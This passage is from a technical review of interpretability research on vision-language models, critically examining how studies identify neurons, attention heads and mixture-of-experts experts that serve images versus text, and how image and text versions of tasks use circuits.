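If each neuron instead gets its most probable label, text-prone neurons are the largest group in LLaVA, and the other three groups are of similar size. InternVL has more visual-prone neurons and far fewer text-prone ones than LLaVA. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because InternVL's developers put more emphasis on visual data and trained the whole model on it. The fixed cut-offs could also explain the difference. If InternVL's activations on text tokens are generally lower, fewer samples will pass the text test than in LLaVA, which would reduce the number of text neurons and increase the number of unknown ones, as the table shows.

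The two models are more alike in where the types occur. Xu and colleagues took the roughly 10,000 neurons with the highest probability for each type and counted them by layer. Visual and text neurons were common in the early and middle layers and rare in the late ones, while multi-modal neurons were more common in the late layers. The researchers infer that the earlier layers process each modality separately and the later layers combine them.

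The text in every sample describes the photograph, so a neuron that fires on a word may still be responding to the photograph. For example, one multi-modal neuron fires on image patches that show doughnuts and on the word "doughnuts". By the late layers, attention has had more opportunity to bring in information from the image, so some neurons there could be counted as responding to text without responding to the words themselves. Running the model on the same descriptions without the photographs would distinguish the two cases, but Xu and colleagues do not report such a test.

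One experiment tested whether a neuron's function can be put into words. GPT-4o received five of the samples that activated a neuron most strongly and wrote a one-sentence explanation of what activates it. Other models then used the explanation to predict where the neuron would fire on new samples. For images, the prediction was a mask that marked each patch as 1 or 0. In LLaVA, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.160 for visual neurons, 0.240 for text neurons and 0.235 for multi-modal neurons.

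These correlations are low. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation, and explanations based on randomly chosen samples did almost as well for visual neurons, at 0.140. The low values are partly due to the masks, which cannot represent degrees of activation. Some neurons also have no single theme. One, for example, responds to both doughnuts and carrots.

Xu and colleagues removed only the neurons they labeled unknown, so they didn't test whether the visual neurons matter more for images than for text. Their labels for the other neurons are evidence only of which kinds of token those neurons respond to.

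### MINER

Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *MINER*, selected neurons by modality and then removed them. They applied their four-stage method to Qwen2-VL and to Qwen2-Audio, a model that processes sound and text.

The first stage divides the input tokens into sets for text, images, video and audio, plus a set for special tokens such as the separators that mark where an image begins. The second stage uses five measures to calculate how important each neuron is to each set. The next table shows these measures for two invented neurons and a set of four tokens. Neuron P has activations of 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and 3.0 on the four tokens, and neuron Q has 0.9 on all of them. For the attention measures, suppose a later token attends to the four tokens with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The four tokens don't attend to it because they come before it.

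| Measure | Definition | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Share of tokens with an activation above zero | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Mean | Average activation | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Maximum | Highest activation | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| Attention received | Average weighted by the attention that the set's tokens receive | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| Attention given | Average weighted by the attention that the set's tokens give | 0.80 | 0.90 |

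The probability measure ranks Q above P, although P has by far the strongest response. Huang and colleagues object to earlier work's reliance on probability alone for the same reason. In the full method, they average each attention measure over all the tokens in the prompt and combine the five measures in a weighted sum.

The attention measures add less than you would expect from their definitions. In the example, the fourth token receives 70% of the attention but a weight of only 0.38, because the formula applies a softmax, a function that turns numbers into positive weights adding up to one, to attention values that have already been through a softmax. These values lie between 0 and 1, so no token can have more than e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of another. Across hundreds of image tokens, the result will be close to a plain average. When the researchers compared the measures, the mean and the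 two attention measures differed in accuracy by at most 0.01 under every selection method.

The third stage adds up each neuron's scores over many samples, giving one total per modality. The last stage selects the neurons with the highest totals, up to 2% of neurons. It has four versions, which differ in whether every layer or every modality gets a fixed quota.

### The assumption that tokens stay within their modality

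All this depends on treating a neuron's activation at a text token as a response to text. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that attention mixes the modalities, but assume that most information stays within its own set of tokens and that only a small part, related to the question, moves across. In support, they report that when Qwen2-VL answers questions about videos, attention is much greater within each set than between the sets.

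The model's design partly explains that result. When a video comes before the question, the causal mask prevents the video tokens from attending to the question, and a video produces many more tokens than a question does. Most attention would therefore stay within each set of tokens even if every text token relied heavily on the video.

The amount of attention is also a poor measure of what it transfers. In the experiment by Kaduri and colleagues, the positions of a three-word request held enough information for a recognisable description of the photograph. A small transfer may determine the answer, as in Huang and colleagues' own example of a question about a car's number plate. They list their assumption about attention among the limitations of their method.

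### Importance without specificity

Huang and colleagues tested the selected neurons by setting their outputs to zero at every position. The next table shows the results for Qwen2-VL. TextVQA has questions about writing in photographs, MSVD-QA has questions about short videos, and MMLU has exam questions without images. The average covers accuracy on these three benchmarks and three scores for captions of COCO photographs.

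| Data used to select the neurons | TextVQA | MMLU | MSVD-QA | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| TextVQA | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| COCO captions | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| MMLU | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| MSVD-QA | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| MMLU and MSVD-QA | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| All four | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

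The method can find neurons that matter. In the strongest case, removing the 2% of neurons it selects lowers the average from 0.56 to 0.24. Removing a random 2% leaves accuracy at 0.89 or 0.90 on what appears to be TextVQA, compared with 0.90 for the intact model.

The removal experiment does not show that the neurons are specific to a modality. The same removal that lowers the average to 0.24 also lowers accuracy on MMLU, which contains no images or videos, from 0.69 to 0.41. Removing neurons chosen from the video questions hurts MMLU accuracy more than removing neurons chosen from MMLU itself (0.44 against 0.59). The video questions also contain text, so their set includes neurons selected for text tokens, and the experiment never compares a purely visual set with a purely verbal one.

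In Qwen2-Audio, neurons selected from MMLU did more damage to speech recognition than neurons selected from speech recordings. The MMLU neurons lowered the speech-recognition score from 0.94 to 0.53 and MMLU accuracy from 0.40 to 0.00. The speech neurons lowered the speech-recognition score only to 0.85, but they reduced MMLU accuracy to 0.01. Guessing among four options would give an accuracy of 0.25, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers on MMLU.

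MINER can select the same neuron for more than one modality because its rule picks neurons with high scores for one modality without requiring low scores for the others. If a general neuron scores 10 for images and 9.9 for text, and a specialised neuron scores 5 for images and 0 for text, MINER may select the general neuron twice and the specialised one not at all. Huang and colleagues note that such overlap can leave them with fewer neurons than they set out to select.

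They also removed the neurons for text, special tokens and images separately and in combination, and found that captions got worse as they removed more groups. But they tested this only on captioning, with no text-only task for comparison.

### Ranking neurons by their effect on a task

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, do without modality labels and rank neurons by how much they contribute to the correct answer. Their method, HONES, first identifies the attention heads that matter most for a task. It then calculates each neuron's contribution at the last position of the prompt:

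contribution = activation × (neuron's output vector · answer vector)

A neuron's output vector is what the neuron adds to the position's vector per unit of activation. The answer vector represents the correct answer in the model's vocabulary. If the two vectors are at right angles, the neuron contributes nothing, even when it is strongly active.

The method repeats the calculation, disrupting one important head at a time. If a neuron's contribution falls, its score for that head is the size of the fall. If the contribution rises, the score is zero. The neuron's final score is the average of these scores, weighted by the importance of each head. For example, suppose that disrupting one head reduces a neuron's contribution from 0.60 to 0.15 and disrupting another increases it. If the heads have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the neuron's final score is 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0, or about 0.34.

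Wang and colleagues tested the ranking on four tasks that used the same COCO photographs: answering questions, reading text in the picture, writing captions and matching pictures with captions. They removed the top 1% of neurons and measured how far performance fell below that of the intact model.

| Ranking | Average fall, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Average fall, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HONES | 18.4% | 21.9% |
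| Mean activation | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| Activation probability | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| HONES without the attention heads | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| Random neurons | 1.2% | 2.0% |

How strongly a neuron responds is a weak guide to its causal importance, though better than chance. Removing the neurons selected by one activation-based ranking, which uses the entropy of their activation probabilities, even improved Qwen2.5-VL's performance on questions by 2.4%.

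The comparison is less informative about the earlier methods as a whole. Wang and colleagues use activation probability to represent MINER, although it was one of the weakest measures in MINER's own tests. They use mean activation to represent Xu and colleagues, who counted tokens above a cut-off and did not rank neurons by importance. For the text-reading task, the printed table has identical results in both models for all three activation-based rankings, to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. HONES still leads on the other three tasks in both models.

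HONES has a smaller advantage over methods that also consider the output. On questions about LLaVA's photographs, it caused a fall of 27.3%, compared with 20.8% for a gradient-based ranking and 18.0% for one based on activation patching in groups.

HONES also found that many neurons serve more than one task. Removing neurons shared by two tasks generally did more damage than removing neurons specific to one task, especially if one of the two was question answering. Captioning was an exception at first, since removing the neurons it shared with text reading did the most damage. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same pictures without the visible text, removing the neurons that captioning shared with question answering did the most damage. The neurons that matter for a task can therefore change with the content of the pictures, even when the modality stays the same.

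All four tasks include an image, so these results cannot separate image neurons from text neurons. Applying the same ranking to text-only questions would show how many of the top neurons are unrelated to images.

### Do text-only models use the same neurons?

In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared vision-language models with text-only models during multi-step reasoning. The text-only models worked on arithmetic word problems, and the vision-language models worked on geometry problems with diagrams. The researchers looked for neurons whose removal changed their layer's output by more than a set amount on every problem.

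Cui and colleagues found 6,312 such neurons in total in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the two models shared 4,703 of them (74.5%). Three other pairs of models shared between 68.3% and 71.5%, and the fifth pair shared 48.0%. They conclude that the two kinds of model use a common set of neurons for reasoning, regardless of modality.

This study counts single rows and columns of the attention matrices as "neurons", whereas the other studies examined feed-forward neurons. Most of the shared neurons are in the matrices that produce attention keys, the vectors that determine how strongly other positions attend to a token. These matrices contain far fewer neurons than the feed-forward layers, so two independent selections concentrated in them would overlap more by chance than selections spread over the whole model.

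The overlap also has more ordinary explanations. Most of the pairs share an underlying language model, so their neurons may have had similar functions before either model's later training. The vision-language models were given a written problem along with the diagram and generated written reasoning, so much of what both kinds of model processed was mathematical text. Comparing the same pairs on material that needs no reasoning would show how much of the overlap is specific to reasoning.

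Setting the shared neurons to zero reduced three vision-language models to a score of zero on every benchmark, while removing the same number of random neurons caused much smaller losses. Cui and colleagues take this as proof that the shared neurons are both necessary for reasoning and specific to it. But one of the benchmarks, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Random answers would be right about half the time, so a score of zero means that the models no longer gave usable answers. The models evidently need these neurons to function, but the experiment provides no evidence that the neurons are specific to reasoning.

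Another experiment copied part of the difference in weights from the text-only model into the vision-language model, but only at the shared neurons. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on a set of visual mathematics problems rose from 48.8 to 53.3, and its score on POPE hardly changed (86.2 to 86.5). LLaVA-Next-8B's mathematics score rose only from 35.8 to 36.5. This suggests that skills learned from text can help with problems that include images, at least in some models. Transferring the same amount of weight difference at random neurons would show whether the gain depends on using the shared ones.

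Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, found almost no overlap between the neurons that contribute most to InstructBLIP's answers to image questions and to text questions. They asked for the same fact in three ways: with the subject's name and no picture, with a picture and a phrase such as "the person in the image", and with both picture and name. They ranked feed-forward neurons by their contribution to the answer, much as HONES does but without the attention heads. On a scale where identical sets score 1, the top 1,000 neurons for name alone and for picture alone overlapped by 0.022. The neurons for picture alone and for picture with name overlapped by about 0.93.

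Fu and colleagues conclude that the model stores the same knowledge in separate places for each modality. However, adding the subject's name hardly changed the top neurons, while adding the picture changed nearly all of them. The same result would occur if the top neurons depended on whether the prompt contained any picture, regardless of how the model identified the subject. One could test this by asking the named question alongside an unrelated photograph. If the top neurons still matched those for the relevant picture, they would reflect the presence of an image rather than how the model reached the fact.

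Model-editing experiments give the conclusion some independent support. When researchers changed a fact using questions with pictures, the model often still gave the old answer to questions without pictures. Fu and colleagues' method changes both sets of neurons and largely avoids this failure, but it also trains on text-only questions, which alone could explain the improvement.

The high overlap found by Cui and colleagues and the low overlap found by Fu and colleagues need not conflict, because the two studies select neurons in ways that favour opposite results. Cui and colleagues keep only neurons that matter on every problem, which excludes any that respond to particular content and leaves those the model needs for almost everything. Fu and colleagues look for neurons that promote one particular answer at the last position, where changing the prompt can change every neuron selected. A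 model could have some neurons that it always needs and still use different neurons to recall a person's occupation from a name and from a face.

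## Which attention heads and experts serve the image, and which the text?

Attention heads and experts seem easier to sort by modality than neurons, because researchers have to choose how high a neuron's activation must be to count. For heads and experts, the model itself computes the exact weight a head gives each token and selects which tokens each expert receives. But these numbers only measure how selectively a head or expert responds to image or text tokens, not how much it affects the model's output.

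### Attention share

A head's weights at any position add up to one. Its attention share for the image is the sum of its weights on the image tokens:

A_img = Σ α_i over the image tokens

The share for text, A_txt, is the same sum over the text tokens. In a decoder model, the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens, so both shares have to be measured from a position after the image and the text.

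In *Behind the Scene*, Cao, Gan and colleagues (2020) used this measure on UNITER, an early vision-language model that processes a caption and a set of image regions in one sequence. UNITER has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. They measured attention from the marker at the start of the sequence because it collects information from both modalities for later tasks. More heads attended to the caption than to the image regions, and the average share of attention was higher for text, especially in the middle layers. They took this to suggest that the model relies more on text for its decisions, but they did not change any heads in this analysis to see whether the output changed.

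Attention shares also depend on the number of tokens. If LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens come with 40 text tokens, a head that attends to every token equally gives the image 576/616, or 93.5%, of its attention. A head that gives the image 60% therefore favours text. Its average weight for a text token is 0.40/40 = 0.01, which is 9.6 times its average for an image token, 0.60/576 ≈ 0.00104.

A normalised share compares the average weights per token, where n is the number of tokens of each kind:

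normalised image share = (A_img / n_img) / (A_img / n_img + A_txt / n_txt)

It is 50% for a head with no preference, regardless of the token counts.

| Share of attention on 576 image tokens | Share on 40 text tokens | Normalised image share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 9% |
| 93.5% | 6.5% | 50% |
| 97% | 3% | 69% |

This correction would probably strengthen the original result for UNITER. Similar models typically receive 36 image regions, so a caption of fewer than 36 tokens would have had the larger share despite being the shorter input.

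The correction matters most when an experiment changes the amount of text. In *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) added written descriptions to furniture assembly diagrams and concluded, partly from attention, that the text shifts models from visual to text-driven reasoning. But extra text lowers the image's raw share of attention even in the uniform head, which has no preference. With 240 text tokens instead of 40, that share falls from 93.5% to 70.6%. The conclusion also has some support from behaviour, since the models became 3.1 percentage points worse on average at matching videos to diagrams.

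The raw share is still useful for measuring the total weight a head puts on the image. A head with an image share of 60% may give the average text token more weight than the average image token, but most of the weight in its output is still on the image.

### Weight without content

A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when no token is relevant. Much of the weight may then go to an attention sink, a token that supplies little content. Suppose a head puts 0.80 of its weight on a marker, 0.15 on the image and 0.05 on the text. Its image share is 15% if the marker counts and 75% if it doesn't. Cao and colleagues left the weights on UNITER's markers out of both the image and text shares, so the two shares do not add up to one.

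An image patch can also attract attention without being informative. In *SparseMM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared heads in LLaVA-NeXT that follow the relevant part of an image with heads that do not. The second group often ignored the image or attended disproportionately to visually insignificant regions. A head that attends to such regions can have a high image share whatever the photograph shows.

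Even a large weight on a relevant token may contribute little to the head's output, which is

output = Σ α_i v_i

where v_i is the value vector that the head computes from token i. Suppose a head has a weight of 0.9 on an image token whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on a text token whose value vector has length 2. The image token contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the text token one of length 0.20, so the text contributes more than twice as much. Value-weighted attention corrects for this by taking the value vectors into account, but it does not show what they contain.

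Heads that attend to the image can obtain different information from it. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a particular shape, such as the star. They then replaced the image value vectors that certain heads received with those from another strip. For the heads that match the word "star" to a panel, this left the answer unchanged in 95.4% of cases, because these heads obtain the panel's location, which was the same in both strips. For a group of heads at the position just before the answer, it changed the answer to the other strip's letter in 93.7% of cases, because these heads obtain the letter itself.

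### Gaze heads

One way to identify heads that follow the content of an image is to change the question and see whether their attention moves. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, did this with strips of six comic panels. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B what was happening in each panel in turn, and recorded how much attention each of its 1,152 heads gave to each panel. The gaze score is a head's average attention to the panel in question:

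gaze score = (A₁₁ + A₂₂ + … + A₆₆) / 6

Here A_kj is the attention to panel j when the question is about panel k, averaged over 500 strips.

Gandikota and Bau score each head by its raw attention to the correct panel, so that heads which barely attend to the image get low scores. A head that gives 0.003 to the correct panel and nothing to the others scores only 0.003, even though its attention follows the question perfectly. However, the score leaves out attention to the wrong panels, so a head that gives every panel 0.15, whatever the question, scores higher than one that gives 0.10 to the correct panel and nothing to the rest. Subtracting the average attention to the other five panels would correct this, since the two heads would then score 0 and 0.10.

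Researchers tested the 100 highest-scoring heads (8.7% of the total) by forcing their attention onto one chosen panel of the strip. The model then answered a question about the strip's main action, and Claude Sonnet, another AI model, judged which panel the answer described. The answer matched the chosen panel in 83.1% of 3,000 trials, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. When the researchers forced the attention of the same number of other heads, the match rate was 14.6%. When they did this to all heads, it fell to 0.9% because the model stopped producing coherent text.

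The same 100 heads also steered longer descriptions. When the researchers directed the heads to a different panel every 50 tokens, the order in which the model described the panels had a 0.87 correlation with the order of the switches. On COCO photographs, directing the heads to an object made the model name it in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% for other heads.

The intervention may take attention away from the text as well as redirect it within the image. It adds a very large number to a head's scores for the chosen panel before the softmax turns the scores into weights. Gandikota and Bau say that attention to text is untouched, but the weights must add up to one, so raising them on the panel lowers them everywhere else, including on the text. If they applied the change as described, the heads lost their attention to the text, which would explain why changing all the heads destroys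 the answer and would make that control less informative.

The control with other heads has a similar problem in smaller models. If the intervention did not affect the answers, they would match the chosen panel in one of six trials, or 16.7%. In the versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters, the control scored only 1.3% and 1.5%, so it probably damaged the text too. The 8-billion-parameter version is a better comparison because its score of 14.6% is close to chance.

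The 9% figure reflects the 100 heads that gave the best result in this model when Gandikota and Bau tried different numbers, so it is not an estimate of how many such heads exist. The best number was 10 in the smallest version and 500 in the largest. Results also varied between model families. Ovis1.5, Qwen2-VL and InternVL3.5 reached 63–69%, but LLaVA-1.5-13B reached only 39.0%, LLaVA-NeXT-7B 35.3% and Bunny-3B 8.3%. Gandikota and Bau suggest that gaze heads may form only when the image encoder trains together with the language model, but they have not tested this directly.

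Steering shows that these heads can determine an answer, but not that the model needs them. In the experiments with letters, Gandikota and colleagues blocked 32 gaze heads from attending to the image, and the model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases. Earlier positions in the prompt also contained information about the letter. When the researchers blocked both routes, accuracy fell to 2.6%.

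They had chosen those 32 heads by activation patching instead of by attention, and 23 of them were among the original top 100. Redirecting the 32 changed the answer as intended in 74.0% of cases, compared with 64.2% for the original 100. The comparison favours the smaller set because they had selected it on the same kind of letter task, but it suggests that selecting heads by attention picks out many of the right ones along with others that add little.

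### Visual heads

Wang and colleagues looked for heads that follow written text in an image. As the model transcribes the text, each output token corresponds to a known region of the picture. If the token a head attends to most lies in that region, the head scores 1 divided by the number of image tokens in the region. Otherwise it scores 0. The head's visual score is its average over all output tokens from 1,000 images.

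Dividing each hit by the number of tokens in the region makes regions of different sizes comparable. If a head's strongest attention fell on one of 576 image tokens at random, it would hit a region of n tokens with probability n/576. Each hit is worth 1/n, so the expected score is 1/576 for every region. The method also gives low scores to heads that always attend most to the same unimportant patch. But it counts only the strongest weight, so a head that puts 0.5 on a marker and 0.4 on the correct region scores zero.

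Fewer than 5% of heads had high scores in the models tested. Wang and colleagues describe most of the others as specialised for text, but a low score shows only that a head does not follow written characters in the image. The head may respond to colour, or rely on neither modality much more than the other.

Masking the visual heads reduced performance on OCRBench and TextVQA much more than masking the same number of random heads. Both benchmarks test reading text in images, and the researchers also used that task to select the heads. Heads selected by locating objects in COCO photographs had a noticeably different distribution.

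A second test limited how many earlier tokens each head could attend to. With an average of 64 tokens per head, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 0.743 on OCRBench when heads with higher visual scores got more tokens, and 0.489 when the researchers assigned the scores at random. With an average of 2,048 tokens, it scored 0.821. The visual scores therefore identify heads that need to attend to many tokens in these tasks. Image tokens make up 90–99% of the input, so the test does not show whether the same heads would need to attend to as many tokens in a long written document.

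Different methods for finding the heads that serve the image can select very different heads. Gandikota and Bau compared their gaze heads with two earlier sets, one selected for unusually high attention to the image and the other for attention concentrated in a small area. Only 13 heads were in the top 100 of all three sets. Steering the model's answers with the two earlier sets worked better than chance, but less well than with the gaze heads.

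### Does sharp attention indicate a correct answer?

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a concentrated attention map is a sign that a model has found the right evidence, as people often assume. The study used LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and measured how attention was distributed over the image patches, not how it was divided between image and text.

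For each layer, they averaged the attention over heads and answer tokens and rescaled it so that the weights m_s on the patches added up to one. They then calculated the spatial entropy:

H = −Σ m_s log m_s

The entropy is 0 if all the attention is on one patch, and log 576 ≈ 6.36 if it is spread evenly over 576 patches. They also counted how many separate areas received the strongest attention.

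Neither measure predicted whether the answer was correct. Across 3,090 cases, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of areas, and both 95% confidence intervals included zero. One plausible reason is that attention can be sharply focused on the wrong object. Averaging over heads could also hide a few informative ones, but selecting the heads that contributed most to the output helped very little, with attention features then explaining at most 8% of the variation in correctness.

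More complex patterns of attention did contain some information about whether an answer was correct. Mann and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish correct from incorrect answers, and measured how often each classifier ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. Chance is 0.5. A classifier that used attention from all 32 layers of one model reached 0.725, and one that used the activations of a single layer reached 0.956.

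Attention still had a causal role. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Hiding any 30% of a photograph may remove useful evidence, so only the additional drop compared with masking random patches can be attributed to attention. Even a large difference would be compatible with the near-zero correlations, because a model can depend on the patches it attends to and still process them incorrectly.

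### Routing counts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores every expert for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. Since we know which tokens came from the image, counting the image and text tokens that reach an expert gives its modality profile.

Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE*, introduced an early mixture-of-experts model for images and text. LIMoE matches images with captions, as CLIP does, but uses one network for both. Some experts specialised in one modality without being assigned to it. In the versions with eight experts, however, most experts handled both.

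LIMoE also shows that the profiles depend on how a model is trained. Its training data had 3 to 17 times as many image tokens as text tokens. The usual penalty for uneven use of experts did not distinguish between modalities, so the router could spread the image tokens evenly and send all the text to one expert, which then ran out of capacity and dropped tokens. Mustafa and colleagues added a penalty that in effect sets a minimum number of experts for text, so the number of text experts was partly their choice. *SMoES* (2026) reports that under ordinary training most experts drift towards handling both modalities, and proposes a method that keeps some specialised.

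Routing counts need the same correction as attention shares. Suppose an expert receives 1% of the selections made by image tokens and 1% of those made by text tokens. If there are 18,000 image selections and 1,000 text selections, it receives 180 and 10. The raw text share is 5%, although the expert has no preference. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lit Up but Not Needed*, use a balanced text share instead:

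balanced text share = P(expert | text) / (P(expert | image) + P(expert | text))

Each P is the fraction of that modality's selections that go to the expert, so the example gives 0.01/0.02, or 50%. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) uses an equivalent score that runs from −1 for an expert that receives only image tokens to +1 for one that receives only text tokens.

Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, avoided the imbalance by sampling 3,840 each of image patches and text tokens. In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers of 128 experts, the experts' text shares formed two groups. One peaked at 0–5%, with 462 experts, and the other at 60–65%, with 433. Image experts were therefore more exclusive than text experts. Gemma-4-26B-A4B also had two groups, but Kimi-VL-A3B was closer to having one.

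The number of image experts depends on the data and the cut-off. On different data, Ge and colleagues found that 983 experts in the same Qwen model had a balanced text share of 5% or less. They call an expert vision-exclusive if its share of image selections is more than ten times its share of text selections and above the average for its layer. By that definition, 727 experts are vision-exclusive, or 11.8% of the total.

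### Removing the experts

A routing count shows which tokens an expert processes, but not whether other experts could replace it. It also doesn't show what information the tokens contain, since a token at a text position may carry information from the image. Ge and colleagues tested both points by removing experts at all positions, only at image positions, or only at text positions. The router then sent each affected token to the next-ranked expert.

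The table shows Qwen3-VL's accuracy in per cent. Besides POPE and TextVQA, it covers MMVP, which uses pairs of pictures that CLIP confuses. It also covers V* and ZoomBench, which test small details. The "dual-use" experts are among the 16 in each layer that image tokens use most, but text tokens use them too.

| Experts removed | POPE | MMVP | V* | ZoomBench | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 55.0 | 83.3 |
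| 727 vision-exclusive | 92.5 | 77.5 | 84.2 | 53.3 | 83.9 |
| 727 random | 92.2 | 79.3 | 77.8 | 50.2 | 83.6 |
| 424 dual-use, everywhere | 54.2 | 49.2 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 15.6 |
| 424 dual-use, image positions only | 90.8 | 80.8 | 80.0 | 50.8 | 84.7 |
| 424 dual-use, text positions only | 59.2 | 46.7 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 21.4 |

The vision-exclusive experts receive a quarter of all image selections, but removing them does no more damage than removing a random set. Each benchmark has only 120 questions, so one answer changes the result by 0.8 points, and the small differences may be noise. The experts were active, receiving more than their share of the patches that showed the relevant object and producing outputs of ordinary size.

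Experts that receive similar amounts of image traffic can differ greatly in how much they affect accuracy. Across all layers, the 16 most-used experts per layer include 344 vision-exclusive experts, which receive 16.5% of image selections, and 424 dual-use experts, which receive 17.7%. Removing the vision-exclusive experts lowered average accuracy on eight image benchmarks by 0.7 points, while removing the dual-use experts lowered it by 31.5.

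Nearly all the damage from removing the dual-use experts came from removing them at text positions, which also lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a text-only test, by 22 points. Qwen3-VL needs these experts to answer questions in general, so they are not image experts, even though image tokens use them heavily.

Ge and colleagues then silenced every routed expert at every image position, without rerouting the tokens. Average accuracy on the five benchmarks fell by 3.0 points in Qwen3-VL and 2.0 in Kimi-VL, but by 25.5 in Gemma-4. The small effect in the first two models may mean that the image encoder had already extracted most of what the questions required. Accuracy fell more on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, by 10 points in Qwen3-VL, 17 in Kimi-VL and 55 in Gemma-4. Even in Gemma-4, silencing only the vision-exclusive experts lowered average accuracy by just 1.0 point, the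 same as silencing a random set, although accuracy on MMVP fell by 5.8 points.

Removing text-exclusive experts had a clearer effect on at least one measure. Without its 213 text-exclusive experts, Qwen3-VL still identified objects from written captions almost perfectly, but the log-odds of the correct answer fell from 13.6 to 10.2. When a task is easy, removing experts can therefore make a model less confident while barely changing its accuracy.

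Ge and colleagues attribute the vision-exclusive experts largely to load balancing, which trains a model to use its experts evenly. Since most tokens come from images, spreading them over experts that text rarely uses is an easy way to balance the load. Kimi-VL balances its experts by adding a learned number to each expert's routing score. When the researchers set these numbers to zero, the model had 53 vision-exclusive experts instead of 144, and its accuracy changed by no more than 5 points on any benchmark.

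## Do an image task and its text version use the same circuit?

An image benchmark and a text benchmark usually differ in much more than modality, so comparing how much performance drops on each after removing a component is a rough test. It is cleaner to give the model the same problem twice, once as a picture and once in words. Nikankin and colleagues did this for five tasks and searched for the circuit the model uses for each version.

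### How to find a circuit

Take the photographs of the black cat and the white cat again, with the question of what colour the cat is. A model gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Let the measure be the logit of "black" minus the logit of "white". Suppose that it is 4 for the black cat (the clean run) and −2 for the white cat (the corrupted run). Patching one head's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the measure to 1. The share of the effect that this restores is

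recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 50%

This doesn't mean the head makes up half of the circuit. Two heads that duplicate each other might each restore 50% alone and only 50% together, and a head that depends on another may restore nothing by itself.

To approximate such effects, Nikankin and colleagues work in the opposite direction and estimate what would happen if they copied each activation from the other input into the clean run. The estimate uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the measure changes as the activation changes:

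estimated effect = | (other activation − clean activation) × average gradient |

If a neuron's activation is 2 in the clean run and 5 in the other, and the average gradient is −0.4, the estimate is |3 × −0.4| = 1.2. The average covers five inputs spaced between the two prompts, because the gradient can change along the way. Each gradient calculation covers all the components at once. Because the estimate is an absolute value, a component that works against the right answer can rank as high as one that supports it.

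The highest-ranked few per cent of components form a candidate circuit. After overwriting everything outside it with the other input's activations, the researchers calculate its faithfulness, which has the same form as the recovery figure:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything overwritten) / (full model − everything overwritten)

If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, −2 for the fully overwritten model and 3 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 5/6, or 83%. This is the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers, not the share of questions it answers correctly. Nikankin and colleagues accept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%, measured on the quarter of the prompts that they held back from the search.

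### Five tasks in two versions

They tested three decoder models on pairs of prompts that ask the same question, once about a text and once about an image. The table gives each model's accuracy on the text version, then on the image version.

| Task | Text version | Image version | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | List of seven objects | Picture of the objects | 79.3%, 70.9% | 49.3%, 66.1% | 89.3%, 73.4% |
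| Arithmetic | Typed calculation | Picture of a calculation | 99.2%, 67.6% | 25.7%, 22.7% | 99.0%, 87.5% |
| Colour ordering | Colours of four objects in a row | Computer-drawn scene | 86.8%, 74.2% | 77.4%, 80.6% | 76.1%, 46.0% |
| Factual recall | Name of a person or landmark | Photograph | 73.5%, 68.1% | 83.4%, 45.0% | 80.7%, 66.5% |
| Sentiment | Description of a scene | Picture of a scene | 97.4%, 92.6% | 98.3%, 69.7% | 98.7%, 92.6% |

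The text version is easier in 13 of the 15 comparisons. The exceptions are Pixtral's results on counting and colour ordering.

Each circuit contains between 1% and 20% of the model's components. The sizes in the paper's appendix average about 5% for text and 13% for images, although the main text gives 7% and 15%. The researchers expected the image circuits to be larger because they counted a component separately at each position, and images take up more positions than the texts.

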